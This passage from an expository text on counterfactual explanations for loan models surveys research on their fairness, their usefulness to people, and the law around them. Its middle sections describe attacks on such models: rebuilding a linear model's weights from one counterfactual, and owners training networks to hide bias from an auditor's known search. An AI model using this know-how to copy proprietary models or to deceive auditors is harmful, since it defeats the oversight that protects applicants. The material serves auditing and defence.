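Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the nine boxes of the three-tree forest. Their average score is then 0.54. Peeling off incomes up to 40 raises the average to 0.63, more than peeling off any other strip. That average is above the lender's threshold of 0.6, but half the applicants with incomes over 40 score below the threshold. Further peeling ends at incomes over 60 and debts up to 10, where everyone scores 0.867. A rule found by bump hunting therefore describes a region's average score, which depends on who is in the data as well as on the model.

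Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, look for a box around one case such that the prediction stays the same everywhere inside it. Such a box supports "even if" statements. Our loan applicant, for example, would be refused even if their income were average, their debt half a standard deviation lower and their years in the job half a standard deviation higher. The logit would be only −0.5, and any smaller improvement within those limits would also lead to refusal. The box covers far more inputs than a single counterfactual does.

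A second box is also possible. It allows income to rise to 0.9 but leaves no room for improvement in debt or years. The loan model's boundary is slanted, so extending a box in one direction eventually means shortening it in another. Someone who saw only the second box might wrongly conclude that income hardly matters. For a tree ensemble, the boxes that Khouna and colleagues compute for their counterfactual maps describe the approved region exactly, but there may be millions of them.

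*DISCOVER* searches for changes to a whole group of cases. The user specifies a target distribution for the model's outputs, and the program looks for a changed group whose outputs match it and whose inputs stay close to the originals. To compare outputs, it sorts the group's scores and the target scores, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If three applicants score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and the targets are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.03. In each round, the program edits only a limited number of cases, those that contribute most to the combined input and output distance.

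Only the distribution of scores matters here, so two applicants could swap scores without changing the output distance, and a solution could even lower someone's score. A solution can show a lender how its pool of applicants would have to differ to meet a target, but it isn't advice for any individual applicant.

### Rebuilding the model from its solutions

A solution can also reveal much more than the lender intended. Suppose our applicant receives the nearest L2 solution, together with the scores before and after the change. They can now work out the whole loan model:

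1. The recommended change is (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). For a linear model, the shortest L2 change points in the same direction as the weights, so the weights are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 2.
2. The scores of 0.047 and 0.5 correspond to logits of −3 and 0. The logit rises by 3 over a distance of 1, so the weight vector has length 3. The vector (2, −1, 2) has exactly this length, so these are the weights.
3. With these weights, the applicant's features add up to −1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The logit is −3, so the constant is −1.

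The applicant can now calculate anyone's score. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one nearest L2 solution is always enough to recover a linear model's decision boundary if every feature can vary freely. Without the scores, the length of the weight vector remains unknown, because doubling all the weights and the constant changes the scores but not the decisions.

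An L1 solution reveals less. If the lender recommends raising income by 1.5 and gives both scores, the applicant learns that income has a weight of 2 and that no other feature has a larger one. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 L1 solutions are enough for a model with p features, so four would do here. If the lender offers only solutions that stay valid under small errors, the attacker also needs ordinary queries, one under L2 and p + 1 under L1. None of this offers much protection against someone who can submit several applications.

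Neural networks have curved or bent boundaries, so an attacker usually trains a copy instead of solving for the weights. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, submitted cases to a network, collected the decisions and DiCE's counterfactuals, and trained a second network on both. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agree. These are the results when the attacker had similar data and knew the network's design:

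| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 89% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 87% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 71% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit card default | 97% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The last column probably makes counterfactuals look more useful to an attacker than they are. On the income data, the copy trained only on decisions classified 76 per cent of people correctly, which is roughly the share who earn $50,000 or less. It may have put almost everyone in that class, and a better-trained copy would have been harder to beat.

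Knowing the data mattered more than knowing the network's design, which made little difference. When Aïvodji and colleagues drew queries at random from all possible inputs, fidelity on the income data was only 84 to 86 per cent after 1,000 queries.

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) improved the attack on lenders that explain only refusals. Counterfactuals lie almost on the original model's boundary, but if the attacker treats them as ordinary approved cases, the copy tends to put its boundary some distance away from them. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore trained the copy to give each counterfactual a score of at least about 0.5, with no reward for going higher. With 400 queries, this raised fidelity from 91 to 94 per cent on the income data and from 89 to 99 per cent on credit card default.

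They also compared different sources of counterfactuals on applications for home-equity credit. The table gives fidelity on test data:

| Counterfactuals from | 100 queries, ordinary training | 100 queries, their training | 200 queries, ordinary training | 200 queries, their training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest L2 search | 91% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Nearest L1 search | 93% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
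| Nearest real case | 93% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| ROAR (allows for model changes) | 91% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| C-CHVAE (uses an autoencoder) | 77% | 80% | 78% | 82% |

Only C-CHVAE made copying the model much harder. Its solutions resemble real data, but this resemblance can't fully explain the result, because the nearest real cases revealed as much about the model as the nearest L1 solutions did.

Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, for a smooth boundary around a convex approved region, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)), where n is the number of random queries and d the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many queries with 3 features, but 1,024 times as many with 21. Their experiments did much better than this rate might suggest, probably because a copy can reach high fidelity on real data without matching the boundary everywhere.

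Copying a model also has legitimate uses. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could pool their explanations to copy a lender's model and estimate their chances before they apply, which is useful where each application lowers a person's credit score. An auditor without access to the model could examine a copy instead. But a copy with 95 per cent fidelity gives a different decision from the original in one case in 20, so the auditor should check any finding against the lender's real decisions.

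### Models trained to pass an audit

An auditor might test for discrimination by comparing how much refused members of two groups would have to change to be approved. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that appear fair in this test but secretly favour one group. They imagine a dishonest model owner who knows which search the auditor will use. The owner trains the network to do three things:

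- predict accurately
- make the auditor's search return solutions at similar average distances for both groups
- make the same search return much closer solutions for the favoured group after a small fixed change, δ, to the starting case

In the loan illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year. If he knows about this change, or the model's owner makes it to his application, he gets advice that is much easier to follow.

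The trick works because a gradient search can stop at a distant solution even when a nearer one exists. Training shapes the slopes so that a search from the real case ends at a distant solution. After the small change, the search starts on a different slope and finds a near one.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about communities in the United States, with 99 features. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime, and the desired result is a low-risk rating. The protected group consists of communities where most residents are black. The table gives the average distance to the solutions, measured with the weighted L1 distance:

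| Auditor's search | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities, with δ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

The manipulated networks were 78 to 81 per cent accurate, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary one, so the manipulation would have been hard to detect from accuracy.

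The distances with δ are measured from the original starting case, not from the altered one. So when the auditor's search with Wachter and colleagues' method returned solutions at an average distance of 35.31, it missed existing ones at an average distance of 1.76. A solution found by a search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. If a gradient search returns similar distances for two groups, the auditor therefore can't conclude that the groups are equally close to approval. That would also require lower bounds, which an exact solver provides, but these networks, with four layers of 200 units each, may be too large for one.

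Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from a randomly altered version of each case cut the advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. The network trained against this search was also less accurate, at 75 per cent. Starting from the average approved case hardly helped, leaving the advantage at 16.9 times. Smaller networks and searches over fewer features also made the manipulation less effective.

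The owner in these experiments always knew the auditor's method. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a network trained to fool one search would also fool another. Until someone tests this, an auditor should use several searches with random starting points and not announce them in advance.

### Comparing groups

Average distances can mislead even if nobody has manipulated the model, because they cover only the people it refuses. Suppose two groups each have three equally qualified applicants, with logits of −3, −1 and 0.2, but the model subtracts 0.5 from every logit in the second group:

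| | Applicants refused | Extra income needed by each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2 of 3 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Second group | 3 of 3 | 1.75, 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.88 |

The penalty makes approval harder for everyone in the second group, but their average is lower because the model now also refuses someone who was just above the threshold. The auditor therefore also has to compare refusal rates and compare people with similar qualifications.

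*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses measures beyond average distance. Equal effectiveness means that recommended changes lead to approval equally often in each group. If the same set of recommendations would get 60 of 100 refused men approved but only 40 of 100 refused women, the set fails this test. Equal choice of recourse means that both groups have a similar number of workable options. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar advice. A method can satisfy the group measures and still treat similar people differently, so the paper proposes a hybrid standard that requires both group and individual fairness.

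Even when a model is fair, the program that chooses which solution to recommend can give unequal advice. Our loan applicant has two solutions at the same L1 distance, raising income or staying longer in the job. If the program recommends the first to one applicant and the second to another with the same features, it violates individual fairness, although the model treats them identically. The program could fix this by offering both options to both applicants.

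Earlier tools used measures like these to audit models. Ezzeddine and colleagues instead train a program to generate recommendations that satisfy them, and report that on three datasets it does so while keeping the recommendations close and plausible. This can make the recommendations fairer, but it doesn't change the model's decisions. If a lender uses such a program, similar recommendations for two groups are no longer good evidence that the model treats them alike, so an auditor has to test the model directly.

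## Do people shown these solutions understand more, and does the law accept them?

Counterfactuals are meant to explain decisions to the people they affect, but few developers of search methods have checked whether those people understand the explanations. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers covering 100 methods. Only 36 of the papers included a study with users, about 25 tested a specific method, and 7 compared one method with another.

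There is little sign that this has changed. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability, of which 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a study with people. This percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one because the search covered every kind of explanation.

Existing studies measure whether people can predict the model's output, whether they make better decisions, and whether they feel informed. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

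### Predicting the model

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to guess whether an app would classify drinkers as over the legal limit for driving. The app used units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person had eaten. In the first 40 cases, participants saw the app's answer after each guess. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units instead of 4. A second group got a causal explanation ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the decision. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without any help.

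| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (sum of ratings) | Trust (sum of ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group answered about two more questions in every 40 correctly than the group that saw only the decision. This was statistically significant, but the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not.

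With practice, participants improved only on questions about sex and eating, which each have two possible values. They didn't improve on alcohol, weight or time, whichever explanation they received. Loan decisions depend mostly on numbers such as income and debt, so applicants may find them just as hard to learn.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) repeated the comparison with 177 people and added an unfamiliar subject. Half the participants judged cases about drinkers, and the other half judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases followed the same logic but used technical names for the features. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but did not predict the app's decisions any better with them. They were right 66 per cent of the time about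 drinkers and 56 per cent about chemicals, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

A newer study, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), also found that explanations did not make people better at predicting a model's output. It showed 236 people a model's predictions of house prices. One group got no explanation, and the other three got an importance score for each feature, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range for each feature instead of a single value. The four groups did about equally well when they later had to predict the model's price for new houses.

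### Making better decisions

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 other people to imagine themselves in the cases and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactuals made more correct decisions overall, but the effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation not due to other factors. For bad outcomes, such as being over the limit, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is more effective when it mentions the bad outcome. When someone is over the limit, a causal explanation mentions this, whereas a counterfactual describes how they could have been under it. A refused loan is also a bad outcome, so the overall advantage of counterfactuals may not carry over to their main use.

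*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether people learn more from plausible solutions than from the nearest ones. Participants played a 12-round online game in which they fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a good diet made the pack grow. After every second round, they saw choices that would have worked better. One group saw the nearest solutions, and the other saw only solutions that occurred in the model's training data.

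The group that saw the nearest solutions had larger packs by the end than the group that saw plausible ones, the opposite of what Kuhl and colleagues expected. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Each round multiplies the pack size from the previous round, so the gaps also reflect earlier choices. The groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they found the feedback or in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

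The result comes from 74 people, after Kuhl and colleagues excluded 10 of the 50 in the nearest group and 16 of the 50 in the plausible group for problems such as inattention. The players knew nothing about alien diets, so they couldn't recognise a realistic solution. A loan applicant knows which salaries are realistic, and usually gets one explanation instead of several rounds of feedback. The study is therefore a good reason to test whether plausible solutions help people, but a poor guide to which solution a lender should give.

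In the house-price study, participants first estimated the true price of each house while looking at the model's prediction and any explanation they were given. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The improvement with ordinary counterfactuals fell just short of significance (p = 0.079; the usual threshold is 0.05). The differences between the three types of explanation weren't significant, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior.

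People who saw ranges were also more likely to let the model set the price instead of setting it themselves, as long as they could see all the features of the house. This was sensible because the model's errors tended to be smaller than theirs. But they were no better at predicting what the model would do. With a less accurate model, the same explanations could make their decisions worse.

The same caution applies to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people acted as lenders. Each accepted or rejected eight loan requests, alone or with one of five kinds of help from a model. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall and made participants follow the model more when it was right, but participants found them less understandable.

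### Feeling informed

Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do. In Cau and Spano's study, people did better with explanations they found harder to understand, while in Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people preferred explanations that didn't help them predict the app's decisions. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation people like but don't learn from can produce unwarranted trust in the system. In their study, people rated counterfactual explanations well above causal ones for satisfaction and trust, but not significantly above the decision alone.

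Ratings can still show what people want from an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which analyses ratings from 206 people, satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people believed it would bring the desired outcome. More complex explanations weren't necessarily less satisfying. But an explanation doesn't show whether the lender will retrain its model before people have made the change, so they may be satisfied with advice that later fails.

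Standard measures only partly match these preferences. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 people in which a distance measure would have selected the solution people preferred in 64 per cent of cases. In a second study, 41 people worked through realistic credit applications over two days. A model of how they choose, based on the results, predicted their preferred solution 84 per cent of the time. This supports the view that the same change takes some people more effort than others, which standard distances ignore. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), a study with 167 participants, also found that standard measures miss important parts of what users consider a good explanation.

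### Mistaking the model for the world

Counterfactuals can also leave people with false beliefs. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system predicted Tom's salary to be below £30,000. A second group learned this too and saw a counterfactual for each of nine features, including one saying that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A third group heard nothing about AI.

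Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change to raise Tom's salary. Those who saw counterfactuals gave higher ratings than those who saw only the AI's prediction, including for office plants and expensive haircuts. They didn't consider the features better predictors of salary, however, so the counterfactuals had specifically changed what they thought causes a high salary.

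The effect was small, but a second experiment with 271 people found it again. It also tested a corrective note, which explained that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations don't show what causes a higher salary. With the note, ratings fell to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. A lender could add a similar note at almost no cost. Tešić and Hahn's results suggest that people confuse claims like "the model would have approved you" and "you would have been more likely to repay" unless someone points out the difference.

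### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this wasn't a binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, which the regulation mentions only in its preamble. They proposed counterfactuals as a way to serve the regulation's aims without requiring companies to disclose their models. As Keane and colleagues point out, the legal case for counterfactuals assumes that people understand them.

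The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since gone further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) than Wachter and colleagues thought the text allowed. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit assessment, she was not creditworthy enough. The credit agency told her little about how it had reached this result and argued that the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value.

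The Court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can express their view and contest the decision.

The judgment also discusses an explanation close to a counterfactual. For profiling of this kind, the national court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The judgment thus permits such an explanation without requiring it, and leaves the decision to the national court. The Court of Justice's press release likewise says that this "could in particular be appropriate".

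That passage doesn't require the change to be the smallest possible or one that the person can make. A single counterfactual may also not be enough, because it doesn't show which other data the model uses. A lender that relies on counterfactuals should therefore list the data used as well and show what happens when each important feature changes.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. Counterfactuals don't remove the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, because even one nearest solution can reveal a linear model.

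The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds to these rights. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, the chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. The lender must tell rejected applicants about the automated processing and how to contest the result, but doesn't have to tell them what would have led to approval.

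Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

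The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its starting date is debatable. Because it covers only high-risk systems, an applicant may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled rejected credit applicants to obtain the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But according to the official commentary, it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

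The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. In the loan model, a feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its value:

| Feature | Applicant's contribution | Average contribution | Change that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | 0 | Up by 1.5 |
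| Debt | −1 | 0 | Down by 3 |
| Years in the job | 0 | 0 | Up by 1.5 |

The notice would list income and debt but not years in the job, where the applicant is average. Yet staying in the job 1.5 standard deviations longer would be enough for approval, while debt would have to fall by twice as much. Both explanations are correct, but the notice describes where the applicant falls short and the counterfactual describes what would reverse the decision. An applicant who reads the notice as advice could spend years paying off debt when staying in the job would have been easier.

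A counterfactual that mentions only years in the job would have the opposite fault of leaving out both factors on which the applicant did worst. An American lender therefore can't replace the required reasons with a nearest solution, but it can offer one as well.

### A score that people can calculate themselves

A lender or credit agency can also use a model simple enough to need no search. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, introduced such a score on 17 March 2026. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa reformiert Score*, the new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, replaces six scores for different industries, and runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA says 83 per cent of people stay in the same class as under the old score for banks, 9 per cent do better and 8 per cent do worse.

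Deutschlandfunk's *Schufa-Score wird transparenter* (2026) reports that people without special knowledge should be able to check their score by adding up the points for each criterion. They can also work out how a change would affect it. Suppose the table gave 40 points for a recent address and 70 for an older one. Someone with a recent address and 680 points could see that staying there would eventually raise their score to 710, if nothing else changed. Unlike a single counterfactual, the table lets them compare every possible change.

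The criteria can be hard to change even for people who know the formula. Four of the 12 are the ages of a bank contract, a credit card, an address and a credit line, and another is past payment problems. Others count recent loans and credit enquiries. Income isn't on the list, so a raise wouldn't affect the score directly. People also can't tell from the points what score a particular lender requires.

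*Neuer Schufa Score* reports that in spring 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores were receiving the new score, and that the others have until the end of 2028 to switch. The old scores also remain a legal issue. Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the SCHUFA score in October, months after the new system had started.

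Consumer advocates also doubt that SCHUFA relies on its published score alone. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reports on an investigation alleging that SCHUFA also uses "invisible" credit scores. Companies can obtain additional credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), but SCHUFA denies that it is less transparent than it claims. If a lender combines the published score with other data, a person can calculate their points correctly and still not know why the lender refused them.
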